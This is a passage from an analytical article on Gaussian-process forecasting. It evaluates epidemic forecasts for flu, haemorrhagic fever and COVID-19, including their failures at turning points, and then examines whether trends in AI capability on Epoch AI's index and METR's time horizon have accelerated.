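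For the forecasts themselves, they used weekly estimates from Google Flu Trends, a service that inferred flu levels from web searches. The data covered 48 states and the District of Columbia over 402 weeks, nearly 20,000 readings in all. They added kernels for geography so that each state's forecast could draw on its neighbours, and compared the result with three simpler methods over 150 weeks:

| Mean squared error | 1 week ahead | 2 weeks ahead | 1 year ahead |
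|---|---|---|---|
| Full Gaussian process | 0.0043 | 0.0128 | 0.290 |
| Gaussian process trained on a subset of the data | 0.0156 | 0.0157 | 0.864 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.0068 | 0.0105 | 0.359 |
| Polynomial regression | 0.0169 | 0.0211 | 1.656 |

One week ahead, the full Gaussian process model's error is 37% lower than that of the nearest-neighbours method, which forecasts from the most similar past readings. Two weeks ahead, its error is 22% higher. Senanayake and colleagues say that the nearest-neighbours forecasts approximately follow the last reading, so at two weeks a forecast close to "no change" is more accurate than an elaborate combination of kernels. At one year the Gaussian process is again the more accurate method, presumably because it models the seasonal cycle, but its error is 67 times as large as at one week.

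*Influenza Forecasting Framework based on Gaussian Processes* (Zimmer and Yaesoubi, 2020) reports better results on reference data from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which runs a yearly flu forecasting challenge. It describes its forecasts as accurate, with small but reliable uncertainty, and competitive with several leading methods. That is a modest claim, but flu baselines are hard to beat. According to *Evaluation of FluSight influenza forecasting in the 2021–22 and 2022–23 seasons* (2024), only 6 of 23 models outperformed the baseline in 2021–22 at forecasting hospital admissions one to four weeks ahead.

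### How much history is enough?

Ak, Ergönül and colleagues (2018) give the clearest answer in *Spatiotemporal prediction of infectious diseases using structured Gaussian processes*, because they deliberately shortened the training record. They forecast Crimean–Congo haemorrhagic fever in Turkey. People usually catch this disease from infected ticks, which are dormant in cold weather, so cases are strongly seasonal. The data were monthly counts for all 81 provinces from 2004 to 2015, with 9,636 cases in total. They trained on the first ten years and forecast the last two.

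Ak and colleagues multiplied four squared exponential kernels, one each for location, year, month and season, so two readings are strongly correlated only if they are close on all four. They set each length-scale to the average distance between training points instead of maximising the marginal likelihood. This avoids the unstable fits described earlier but rules out learning the right values from the data.

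The comparison models were random forests and boosted regression trees, two standard machine-learning methods that combine many decision trees. Each model's score was its root mean squared error divided by the error from always predicting the average of the test data, so a score of 1 is no better than predicting that average. The Gaussian process scored 0.53, boosted trees 0.75 and random forests 0.88. The Gaussian process was also the best at predicting counts in provinces left out of the training data, with a score of 0.70 against 0.90 and 0.93. However, over 100 random divisions of the provinces, its advantage over boosted trees on this second measure was not statistically significant.

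The errors for the two forecast years depended heavily on the length of the training record:

| Years of training data | Readings | Error relative to a constant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,944 | 1.02 |
| 4 | 3,888 | 0.83 |
| 6 | 5,832 | 0.58 |
| 8 | 7,776 | 0.64 |
| 10 | 9,720 | 0.53 |

With two years of data, almost 2,000 readings, the Gaussian process did slightly worse than a constant equal to the average of the test data. The constant has an unfair advantage, since nobody knows that average beforehand. Still, the number of readings is a poor measure of how much a model can learn from them, because 81 provinces observed over the same two summers provide only two examples of how one year differs from the next.

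Ak and colleagues did not include a simple seasonal model like those that did well in the dengue contest. For a disease this regular, each province's average for the calendar month might have been hard to beat. They also scored only the central forecasts, as did Senanayake and colleagues, so neither study shows whether its prediction intervals were reliable.

### Logarithms, counts and outside data

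Case counts violate the assumptions of a Gaussian process because they can't be negative and they vary much more when they are high. Ak and colleagues therefore modelled the logarithm of the count plus one (adding one because many counts are zero), then converted the forecasts back.

Forecasting the logarithm of case counts expresses errors as percentages rather than numbers of cases. If the forecast has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, the 95% interval runs from 38 to 266 around a central forecast of 100 cases, and from 3.8 to 27 around a central forecast of 10. The intervals are lopsided, which suits an epidemic because cases can rise by more than 100% but cannot fall by more than 100%. Exponential growth also becomes a straight line on the log scale, as with METR's time horizon. However, converting the central forecast back to cases gives the median. The mean is 13% higher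 in this example, so anyone who adds up converted forecasts to plan hospital beds will order too few.

Logarithms work less well for rare diseases, where most counts are zero or one. In *Gaussian Process Modelling of Infectious Diseases Using the Greta Software Package and GPUs*, Gunn, Sengupta and Swallow (2025) modelled weekly tuberculosis counts in the English Midlands. They calculated the expected number of cases in each area from its population, multiplied it by a relative risk, and used a Gaussian process for the logarithm of that risk rather than of the count. The observed count then follows a probability distribution for whole numbers. The posterior has no exact formula, so a computer has to approximate it by repeated sampling. They trained the model on 6,760 counts from two years and forecast the next four weeks.

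Gunn and colleagues found that the choice of kernel affected how well the model extrapolated. Xu and colleagues, who used Gaussian processes to reconstruct past infection rates, found that changing the kernel made little difference except to the smoothness of the curves. These findings are compatible because the kernel matters much more beyond the last observation than between observations.

Other data can help if they are available sooner than case reports. *Continuous Artificial Prediction Markets as a Syndromic Surveillance Technique* (2020) describes a model by Lampos and colleagues (2015) that used a Gaussian process to relate the frequency of web searches, the kernel's input, to the level of flu. A separate time-series model accounted for recent flu levels. Over five seasons, the model was more accurate than Google Flu Trends and a standard linear method, although it underestimated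 the peak of the unusual 2009–10 season.

Adding data that seems relevant can also make forecasts worse. Mosquitoes transmit dengue and depend on the weather, yet the contest entries that used climate data scored 0.14 lower on average than those that didn't. Past case counts probably already contain the seasonal pattern. To improve on that pattern, a forecaster would need to know the coming season's weather, which is hard to forecast.

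### Adding a model of the disease

A new disease has no past seasons, so She and colleagues had no earlier COVID-19 epidemics to match when they fitted a Gaussian process to British COVID-19 data. A forecaster in this position can get some of the missing information from a compartmental model and use the Gaussian process only for what that model doesn't explain.

Xu and colleagues kept the standard equations for susceptible, infectious and removed people but let the infection rate vary over time. Since a rate can't be negative, they wrote it as

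β(t) = β* / (1 + exp(−g(t)))

where g is a Gaussian process and β* is an upper limit. However far g wanders, the rate stays between zero and β*. They applied this to a smallpox outbreak in Abakaliki, Nigeria, with 30 detected cases in a population of 120. The estimated rate rose slightly and then slowly declined, and its values were very similar to the constant rate that a simpler model gives. For a respiratory outbreak of 40 cases on the island of Tristan da Cunha, they concluded that a constant rate would have been reasonable too. The Gaussian process did no harm in these small outbreaks, but it also found little that a one-parameter model would have missed. Neither exercise was a forecast.

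Another approach uses a Gaussian process for the growth rate of infections. *A Bayesian model for repeated cross-sectional epidemic prevalence survey data* describes a version with a squared exponential kernel and a mean of zero, and notes that its growth rate drifts back towards zero. Because of this prior mean, the model predicts that every epidemic will soon stop growing. Suppose that infections are growing by 10% a day, the length-scale is ten days, and the model is given today's exact growth rate but no other data. Its central forecast is for infections to level off at about 3.5 times today's number, whereas at a constant growth rate they would be 20 times as high after 30 days.

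Li and Gu combined both parts in forecasts of COVID-19 deaths for 2,277 US counties. In their compartmental model, people are infectious for five days on average and take another ten to recover or die. Only two quantities per county had to be fitted numerically. The model calculated each day's transmission rate from confirmed cases, the share of tests that were positive, and deaths. One Gaussian process extrapolated the transmission rate, and a second modelled the remaining error:

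observed deaths = compartmental model + Gaussian process + noise

This amounts to a Gaussian process with the compartmental model as its mean function. As the influence of the latest observations fades, the forecast returns to a plausible epidemic curve. The kernel for the errors is exp(−(r/b)^1.9), where r is the gap in days and b is fitted for each county. An exponent of 2 would give the squared exponential. Li and Gu chose 1.9 to avoid numerical problems when inverting the covariance matrix. This exponent also makes the curves too rough to have a slope.

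The model was trained on data up to 20 September 2020 and forecast the next three weeks. The correlation between forecast and actual deaths was above 0.999, but a forecast of no further deaths would probably have scored very well too, because the deaths were cumulative totals, which differ enormously between counties and change little in three weeks. The coverage is better evidence, since about 95% of the later observations fell inside the 95% intervals, as they should. Still, the 2,277 counties were far from independent tests, because they all shared the same three weeks of the same pandemic.

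A harder test was forecasting from 1 December 2020, when deaths were rising steeply across the country. Li and Gu judged the 21-day forecasts reasonably accurate for all of the ten largest counties in Florida and the ten largest in California. The delay between infection and death probably helped. It averages 15 days in their model, so many of the people who would die in the next three weeks had already caught the virus, while almost none of those who would die in the third month had. The 90-day forecasts captured the rise in most counties but underestimated deaths in a few, and Li and Gu concede that an accurate forecast over that period "may be an almost impossible task".

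## What happens to the forecasts when an epidemic changes course?

When an epidemic changes course, forecasts usually miss the change, and their intervals are usually too narrow to include what actually happens. This is true of Gaussian processes and also of most other methods, as the millions of forecasts that teams published during the COVID-19 pandemic show.

### Forecasting growth instead of cases

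She and colleagues tested a Gaussian process on British daily case counts from March 2022 to February 2023, a year with several waves of infection. They replaced each day's count with the average of the 30 days ending on that day. Writing I(t) for this smoothed count, they then calculated its growth over a week on a log scale:

Δ(t) = log I(t) − log I(t−7)

Δ is positive when cases are rising and negative when they are falling. A value of 0.1 means cases are about 10.5% higher than a week earlier. The researchers modeled Δ as a Gaussian process with a mean of zero and a squared exponential kernel. They trained the model on 30 days of data, forecast the next 20 days, and repeated this through the year.

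She and colleagues modelled growth, Δ, because differences between the logarithms of case counts are closer to normally distributed than the counts themselves. This choice also affects which changes of course are hard to forecast. Suppose Δ falls steadily from 0.2 to 0.1, then to 0 and −0.1. Cases peak when Δ reaches 0, but Δ is following a straight line, which a smooth model can extrapolate. Forecasting is harder when Δ stops falling and starts to rise, or the reverse, and they found lower accuracy at those moments.

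They compared the Gaussian process with three other methods:

| Method | Coverage of 95% intervals | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 94.29% | 0.0011 |
| Polynomial regression | 72.00% | 0.0183 |
| Nearest neighbours | 51.00% | 0.0046 |
| Neural network | 43.67% | 0.0070 |

The Gaussian process was clearly the best of the four methods, with a typical error of about 0.033, or roughly 3% in the ratio of one week's cases to the previous week's. The most informative comparison is with nearest neighbours, which averaged the three training days closest to the forecast date. For any future date those are the last three days, so the method forecast that growth would stay at its recent level. A forecast of no change was hard to beat in the influenza forecasts described earlier, but here the Gaussian process had a squared error about three quarters lower than that of nearest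 neighbours.

She and colleagues attribute most of the misses to abrupt changes in the trend, too few data, or both. There were not many misses to explain. A coverage of 94.29% corresponds to 264 days out of 280, which would be 14 forecasts of 20 days each, with 16 missed days in total. Errors on neighbouring days tend to go together, so the test is closer to 14 observations than to 280. A single forecast that missed on all 20 of its days would have brought coverage down to 92.86% on its own. (The other methods' percentages correspond to 300 days, so they apparently did not face exactly the same test.)

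### How much of this is due to smoothing?

The 94.29% figure depends heavily on the 30-day average. She and colleagues repeated the forecasts with six other smoothing windows, and coverage was much lower with all of them:

| Smoothing window | Coverage of 95% intervals | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day (no smoothing) | 80.94% | 0.0100 |
| 3 days | 83.12% | 0.0087 |
| 5 days | 86.25% | 0.0064 |
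| 10 days | 79.67% | 0.0031 |
| 20 days | 74.67% | 0.0028 |
| 30 days | 94.29% | 0.0011 |
| 50 days | 73.46% | 0.0009 |

She and her colleagues regard a 30-day window as the best balance between removing noise and keeping the underlying pattern. But such a trade-off should make coverage change gradually with window length, and coverage is about 20 percentage points lower at both 20 and 50 days. With only 14 forecasts, luck is a plausible explanation. They also compared the windows on the same year of data that produced the headline figure, so they have not tested the 30-day choice on new data. Average coverage over the other six windows is about 80%, which is probably a better guide to what a forecaster should expect from these intervals.

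The noise level raises a similar concern. When fitting the model to the whole year, She and colleagues chose a noise variance of 0.002 so that 98.18% of the data would fall inside the 95% band. If they kept this value for the forecasts, they had chosen it using data from the days the model was supposed to predict.

Smoothing also removes much of the abruptness before the data reach the model. Suppose cases are steady and then suddenly start growing by 5% a day. Without smoothing, Δ climbs from 0 to its new value of 0.34 within a week. With 30-day averages, it reaches only 0.05 after one week, 0.15 after two, 0.24 after three and 0.31 after four, and it doesn't reach its full value until day 36. The sharp bend becomes a five-week ramp, the kind of curve that a squared exponential kernel handles well. But smoothing also causes a long delay. One week after the bend, the smoothed series shows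 growth of 5% a week, when cases have risen by 41%.

The averages being forecast also include days already observed. A 30-day average for ten days ahead includes 20 such days, and even on the last day of a 20-day forecast, a third of the average is already known. Errors therefore shrink as the smoothing window grows, whether or not the model is any better at predicting new infections. Coverage need not improve as errors shrink. The 50-day window has the smallest errors and the lowest coverage, so its intervals must have narrowed even more than its errors did.

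### An error bound with a speed limit

She and colleagues also derived a bound on the forecast error. Let Δ̄(t) be the true growth without measurement error, m(t) the forecast, and s(t) the model's standard deviation for that date. With probability at least 1 − δ,

|Δ̄(t) − m(t)| ≤ √γ s(t) + (L + Lₘ)τ + √(γLᵥτ)

where γ = 2 log(T/(2τδ) + 1/δ)

T is the length of the whole period in days, and τ is the greatest distance allowed between a forecast date and the nearest training date. L is a Lipschitz constant, a cap on how fast true growth can change. If L = 0.01 per day, true growth cannot change by more than 0.01 in a day or 0.07 in a week. Lₘ and Lᵥ are the corresponding caps for the forecast and its variance, and the forecaster can calculate both from the kernel and the data.

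The proof divides the period into stretches of length 2τ. It uses the normal distribution to bound the error at one point in each stretch, then uses the three caps to limit how much larger the error could be elsewhere in the stretch. The first term in the bound comes from the normal distribution, and the other two come from the caps.

She and colleagues set δ = 0.05, T = 50, τ = 5 and L = 0.01 in their example. This makes γ about 9.6, so the first term is 3.1 standard deviations, compared with 1.96 for an ordinary 95% interval. The cap on true growth adds L × τ = 0.05, and the other caps add more.

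The value of L is an assumption, and a sudden change can easily violate it. In the example where cases start growing by 5% a day, unsmoothed Δ rises by 0.34 in a week, about five times what the cap allows. Even with 30-day smoothing, it rises by nearly 0.10 in the second week. An instantaneous jump in Δ would violate any finite cap. The bound doesn't apply to a series that breaks the cap, and a forecaster can't tell from calm-period data how high the cap should be. A cautious forecaster could choose L = 0.05, but that alone would add 0.25 to the bound, the difference between steady cases and growth of 28% a week.

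The bound has two other gaps. The step that uses the normal distribution treats the true curve as a draw from the Gaussian process, so the bound relies on having the right kernel. The bound also requires every forecast date to be within τ days of a training date. The forecasts extend 20 days beyond the last training day, but τ is 5, so only the first five days of each forecast meet this condition. Setting τ to 20 would meet the condition for the whole forecast, but would raise the allowance for changes in true growth from 0.05 to 0.20.

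### Other models missed the turns too

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub provides much more evidence about changes of course. The CDC and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched it in April 2020 to collect weekly forecasts from many teams and combine them into an ensemble. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) compared 28 of its models, including the ensemble, on forecasts of deaths one to four weeks ahead. Across the 50 states and 79 weeks, the models' 95% intervals contained the observed number of deaths between 31% and 93% of the time, with a median of 79%. The ensemble's intervals contained it 90% of the time.

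These averages include many uneventful weeks. Cramer and colleagues looked separately at selected states during four waves in which deaths changed rapidly. The models generally predicted too few deaths as deaths rose and too many as they fell. The ensemble's 95% intervals covered less than 80% of the outcomes in the North Dakota and Florida waves. In Louisiana and Michigan they covered at least 95%, but only because they were very wide.

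Cases are harder to forecast than deaths because rising cases give warning of later deaths, while cases have no equally reliable early signal. *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* (Lopez, Cramer and colleagues, 2024) evaluated 9.7 million case forecasts and found that coverage of the 95% intervals dropped below 50% while cases were growing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves. In November 2020, even the ensemble's one-week-ahead forecasts for states and territories had coverage below 50%. The CDC stopped publishing the case forecasts in December 2021. In the last set it published, the actual number of cases fell outside the 95% interval for most locations at every horizon.

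Lopez and colleagues also sorted the weeks into rises, peaks, falls and low points. Teams most often predicted an increase for weeks that turned out to be peaks. They had noticed the rise and extended it, much as a smooth Gaussian process would.

The Hub's baseline model is a useful comparison because it cannot predict a turn. Its central forecast is last week's number, and its uncertainty is based on past week-to-week changes. Only 7 of 22 teams' models beat it on state-level cases. It outperformed most teams even during rises and falls, when a flat forecast is bound to be wrong, because its intervals were wider. Overconfidence therefore caused much of the teams' poor performance, and it is easier to correct than a failure to foresee the turn.

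One model, LNQ-ens1, had close to 95% coverage in all four phases. It combined three machine-learning models, using weights its team chose by hand each week. But the team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta and Omicron waves, so its record leaves out two of the three periods in which the other models did worst.

Changes in reporting may also explain some of the misses. *Forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states using reconstructed incidence data* found notably worse forecasts in the early pandemic and the Omicron wave than in between. Test shortages and reporting delays were common in the early months, and Omicron put health systems under great strain. A sudden change can affect both the epidemic and how people measure it, and a forecaster who sees only the counts cannot easily separate the two effects.

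Scoring forecasts only at turning points would also be unfair. Cramer and colleagues point out that it could reward a model that regularly predicts drastic changes, even in the many weeks when nothing drastic happens.

### Did mechanistic models do better?

Mechanistic models, such as compartmental models, should be able to predict some turns because they account for immunity. If each infected person would infect two others in a fully susceptible population, cases stop growing once half the population is immune. A compartmental model can predict this peak while cases are still rising. A Gaussian process fitted only to the case curve can't, because it has no information about immunity.

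Many turns in an epidemic come from outside the model, such as a new variant or a lockdown, and modellers have to make assumptions about them. *A retrospective assessment of forecasting the peak of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.1* describes projections for England from December 2021, before Omicron had caused any rise in hospital admissions. The modellers assumed that Omicron was half as severe as Delta. They projected a peak of 13,600 admissions a day with the weakest controls they considered and about 1,850 with the strongest. A Gaussian process trained on admissions could not have produced either number, because the data contained no trace of the coming wave. The mechanistic model could project a peak for each set of assumptions, but the projections differed by a factor of about seven depending on the controls assumed.

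This flexibility did not make mechanistic models reliably more accurate. Cramer and colleagues found both mechanistic and statistical models among the best forecasters of deaths. The individual models with the highest and lowest coverage, UMass-MechBayes at 93% and UCLA-SuEIR at 31%, were both compartmental. Of the three case-forecasting models that assumed behaviour would change during the forecast period, only one beat the flat baseline at both state and national level.

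*The influence of model structure and geographic specificity on predictive accuracy*, the largest comparison of model types, covers 181,851 predictions of cases and deaths from 47 models in the European COVID-19 Forecast Hub. Some types looked better on simple averages, but little systematic difference remained after adjusting for the difficulty of each prediction. In *The influence of ensemble size and composition on the performance*, Becker, Sherratt and colleagues (2026) used forecasts from the same hub for five countries and found no clear advantage in combining different model types over combining models of one type. However, they had few single-type ensembles to compare.

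These results are averages over all phases of the epidemic, so mechanistic models could still have an advantage when the epidemic changes course. *Evaluation of respiratory disease hospitalisation forecasts using synthetic outbreak data* (Béchade, Lundh and Gerlee, 2026) comes closer to testing this. The researchers simulated 324 outbreaks, a quarter of them with sudden lockdowns, and compared 14 models, none of which was a Gaussian process. When the forecast horizon increased from 7 to 14 days, every mechanistic model moved up in the average rankings, and every model that extrapolated from recent values by regression moved down.

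The best model also depended on how fast the disease was spreading. A statistical model that used hospital numbers, infections and mobility together did very well while transmission was high. When transmission was minimal, a compartmental model with mobility data did best. But a plain exponential curve had the lowest average percentage error at both horizons. The simulator was itself mechanistic, which may have favoured models built on similar assumptions. Béchade and colleagues grouped their rankings by the level of transmission, not by whether it had just changed.

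None of these comparisons reports separate results for Gaussian processes, so they can't show whether Gaussian processes are better or worse than average at turning points. They do show that forecasts often miss turns, and that using a mechanistic model doesn't reliably prevent this. A Gaussian process with fixed parameters has a more specific weakness, which is that its intervals don't widen after a surprise. The Hub's flat baseline avoids this because it calculates its uncertainty from past weekly changes, including the large ones.

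### Looking for the cause of the turn

Another way to forecast a turn is to look for data on what is causing it. Suppose an old variant causes 1,000 cases a week and halves every week, while a new one causes 10 and doubles. Total cases over the next six weeks are about 520, 290, 205, 223, 351 and 656. The total turns sharply upward after the third week, even though each variant follows a straight line on a log scale. Smooth models fitted to each variant separately would predict this turn, which a smooth model of the total would probably miss.

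Osthus, Murph and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging synthetic and genetic data to improve epidemic forecasting*, compared two ways of forecasting COVID-19 cases in US states. They trained neural networks on simulated outbreaks and on data from other respiratory diseases, without any COVID-19 data. They then either gave the networks total cases, or gave them separate counts for each variant and added up the forecasts. At the peak of the Omicron wave in New Mexico, the networks that used totals forecast level or slightly falling cases, while those that used variant counts correctly forecast a steep drop.

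From July 2020 to December 2021, all versions of the model had coverage between 84% and 88%, compared with 80% for the Hub's ensemble. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Osthus and colleagues worked with final data, and the variant counts would have arrived too late to use in real time.

Variant data improved the forecasts substantially just before and during falls in cases, but made little difference just before and during rises, when a warning would be most valuable. By one measure, forecasts based on total cases tended to be slightly better at those times. This may be because a new variant has caused few recorded cases at that stage, so its growth rate is still hard to estimate.

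## Have AI capability trends jumped or bent so far?

AI capability trends have sped up at least once, in 2024, at about the time OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, that September. Reasoning models are language models trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), scores appear to have jumped modestly and then kept rising faster than before into 2026. How sudden the change looks on other measures depends partly on the tasks and the scale used.

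### Eight curves for four records

The most systematic comparison is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), which uses four records of progress. Two are the ECI and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The third is an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and the fourth comes from WeirdML V2, a benchmark in which models write machine-learning code for unusual problems. Epoch AI fitted eight curves to each record:

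| Curve | Formula (t in years) | Change it allows |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | None |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Level jump and slope change |
| Broken line | Straight, with at most one bend | Slope change |
| Log-augmented line | a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)^p, with p > 1 | Gradual acceleration |
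| Exponential | a + be^(ct) | Ever-faster acceleration |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Growth to infinity by a fixed date |

Curves with more parameters nearly always fit past data better, so Epoch AI compared the curves by their forecasts. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the models released by June 2024 and forecast all the later ones. It then repeated this through the rest of the record, adding one model to the training data each time. This is called expanding-window cross-validation. The main score was the typical error on models released within six months of the last training point, a horizon Epoch AI chose in advance.

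On three of the four records, separating reasoning models from other models gave the best forecasts. Reasoning models started from a higher level than other models and then improved two to three times as fast. The result held up when Epoch AI prepared the data in different ways, including one that prevents frequent releases from looking like fast progress.

The winning curve's margin was not decisive. Epoch AI repeatedly dropped an observation or a short block of data, and counted a curve among the best if it beat the winner in at least 5% of these trials. Several accelerating curves also did well for each record. The evidence that progress sped up is therefore much stronger than the evidence for which curve it now follows.

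The reasoning split also relies on information that no forecaster had before the break. The distinction between reasoning and non-reasoning models meant little before September 2024, and nobody could have estimated the second line until several reasoning models existed. The split's success shows that two lines forecast well after a break, but not that anyone could have forecast the break from the earlier scores.

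WeirdML V2 was the exception, with a single straight line forecasting it best and no sign of acceleration. Epoch AI suggests this is because the benchmark allows only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not focused their recent training on such conditions. But the record contains only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a real change in slope could easily go undetected. The three records that accelerated mostly measure programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers and reinforcement learning works well. Epoch AI warns that progress on other skills may not have sped up as much.

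### How large was the break?

Since September 2024, the highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI, while the best non-reasoning models improved by 6 points a year. On the day o1-mini came out, a straight line fitted to the reasoning series was 4.7 points above one fitted to the non-reasoning series. That jump is about nine months of progress at the old pace, or roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon.

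The change was concentrated in two models, o1-mini and o1. The record rose by only 3.8 points in the 15 months between GPT-4 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024. Over the next six months it rose by 12.7 points, 6.6 with o1-mini and another 6.0 with o1. Each of the next eleven record-holders, up to Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, beat the previous record by at most 3.2 points. Their scores were typically about one point from the new line.

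This break would not have been especially surprising under a Gaussian process. In the earlier example with α = 1 and β = 1 year, one unit was two doublings of the time horizon, or about 10 ECI points. The rise of 12.7 points in six months was 9.7 points more than the old trend would have produced, an excess of nearly one unit. Before conditioning on any data, the chance of an excess at least that large over six months is about 2% with a squared exponential kernel and about 14% with Matérn 1/2. These parameters are illustrative, not fitted to the ECI. The 2% figure depends heavily on the rise taking six months, since the chance of a one-unit rise within two months was one in a billion with the same kernel.

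An earlier analysis by Epoch AI described the same acceleration as a change in slope alone. The pace of the best ECI scores rose by 90%, from about 8 to about 15 points a year, starting in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models. The early date may be a side effect of fitting a bend to a series that jumped, because a continuous line has to steepen before the jump to reach the higher level in time. The two lines fitted above, extended backwards, cross in February 2024, before reasoning models had affected the scores. A forecaster who assumes the wrong kind of change can therefore also get its date wrong.

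The same analysis found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon, starting in October 2024. Progress sped up in the same year in both records, but by different amounts.

### METR's time horizon

METR's data at first seemed to show a steady trend. The first version of METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) put the time horizon of the best models, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, at around 50 minutes in March 2025. The horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) notes that the doubling time may have shortened to four months in 2024.

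In January 2026, METR changed the test. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and doubled the number that take people eight hours or more, from 14 to 31. METR then re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The estimated doubling time depends on both the starting year and the set of tasks:

| Models released | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days* |
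| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

*Using the original estimates for models released before 2023.

Progress speeds up down each column. The doubling time since 2023 is about a fifth shorter in the second column than in the first, mostly because METR used different tasks to measure the same models. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. A trend can therefore change by this much because of the test alone.

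One widely discussed jump did not happen. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) recalls reasonably strong arguments that much larger reinforcement learning runs might raise the horizon to eight hours by August 2025. GPT-5, released that month, had a horizon of 2.3 hours on the original tasks. He estimates that the horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 210 days historically, but writes that the faster progress "didn't involve any very large jumps".

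Claude Opus 4.6 looked more like a jump when it came out in February 2026. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours, compared with about five for Claude Opus 4.5, released 73 days earlier. Using METR's estimate of 5.3 hours for the older model, the horizon doubled 1.2 times in that period, compared with 0.8 times at the pace since 2024. The excess is less than half a doubling, while the 95% interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, a range of more than three and a half doublings. That interval is wide enough to be consistent with either a real jump of one doubling or no jump at all.

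In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues estimated that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months, or 110 days. The best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. The new doubling time is about half the original seven months, which confirms that progress is much faster than the original trend. But it is slightly longer than the 89 days METR had estimated for models released since 2024, so there is no sign of a second acceleration. A modest acceleration could have gone unnoticed because the tasks differ.

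Errors in the human task times probably don't explain the trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in those times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were much less certain. For example, counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line on a log scale without changing its slope. METR may also have recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which would change the slope, but the analysis could not test for this.

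### A forecast of a plateau

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a sigmoid, rather than an exponential, to METR's horizons for 15 leading models. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises faster and faster until its inflection point, then slows and levels off. They put the inflection point on 6 June 2025, eight months before they published the paper.

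Their sigmoid fitted the data closely, with a typical error of about 5 minutes, compared with 18 minutes for METR's exponential. But this comparison favours the sigmoid, because they fitted it to the horizons in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithms. A fit in minutes depends almost entirely on the most recent models. It gives a 5-minute error the same weight for every model, even though that error is small for a model with a two-hour horizon and 150 times the horizon of GPT-2.

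A sigmoid of this kind is halfway to its ceiling at the inflection point. METR's original estimates were 94 minutes for o3 in April 2025 and 109 minutes for Grok 4 in July, so the curve was probably at about 100 minutes in June, with a ceiling of roughly 200 minutes, a little over three hours. Later models quickly passed that ceiling. Claude Opus 4.5, which was out before the paper appeared but was not among the 15 models, had a horizon of about five hours. Even the lower end of the interval for Opus 4.6 is above the ceiling, and the 27 hours measured in November 2026 is about eight times the ceiling.

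Ge and colleagues also proposed a model with two sigmoids, one for the underlying language model and one for reasoning. They multiplied the two effects because they argued that reasoning makes a good base model much more useful. The base sigmoid had its inflection point in November 2024 and the reasoning sigmoid in June 2026. A series of such sigmoids, each starting as the last one flattens, can look like unbroken exponential growth. On this view, the smooth trend lasts only as long as new breakthroughs keep coming.

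This second model followed METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026 and then levelled off. Cotra calculated that the trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. AI models had passed that by November, so the second model's forecast was much further off than the trend. Ge and colleagues did not present either model as a firm forecast. They wanted to show that so few data points cannot rule out a plateau, and they were right. The same 15 AI models supported both this sigmoid and an exponential, which also turned out too slow.

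Cotra raised her forecast above the trend because progress might have sped up. In January 2026, her median for the end of the year was 24 hours, with a 20% chance of more than 40 hours. By March she thought this was much too low. The November figure suggests that her January forecast was fairly good and she overreacted to a single high reading with a very wide interval.

### Steady ability, sudden results

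A steady rise in ability can produce a sudden rise in test results. Epoch AI's mathematics index uses a standard formula for the chance that a model answers a question correctly:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a sets how sharply the question separates weaker from stronger models. Suppose each new model gains one unit of ability. With a = 1, four successive models might succeed 12%, 27%, 50% and 73% of the time. With a = 3, the same models would succeed 0.2%, 5%, 50% and 95% of the time. Someone who saw only the second set of results would think the third model was a breakthrough.

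Long tasks can have the same effect. Suppose a task has 50 steps, a single mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. Each new model again gains one unit of ability, which now multiplies its odds of getting a step right by 2.7:

| Model | Success on one step | Success on all 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 0.00002% |
| 2 | 88.1% | 0.2% |
| 3 | 95.3% | 9% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 40% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 71% |
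| 6 | 99.8% | 88% |

Ability rises steadily, while the success rate on a single step improves by less and less. The success rate on the whole task stays near zero for the first two models, then rises by about 30 points with each of the two models after the third. All three descriptions of progress are correct.

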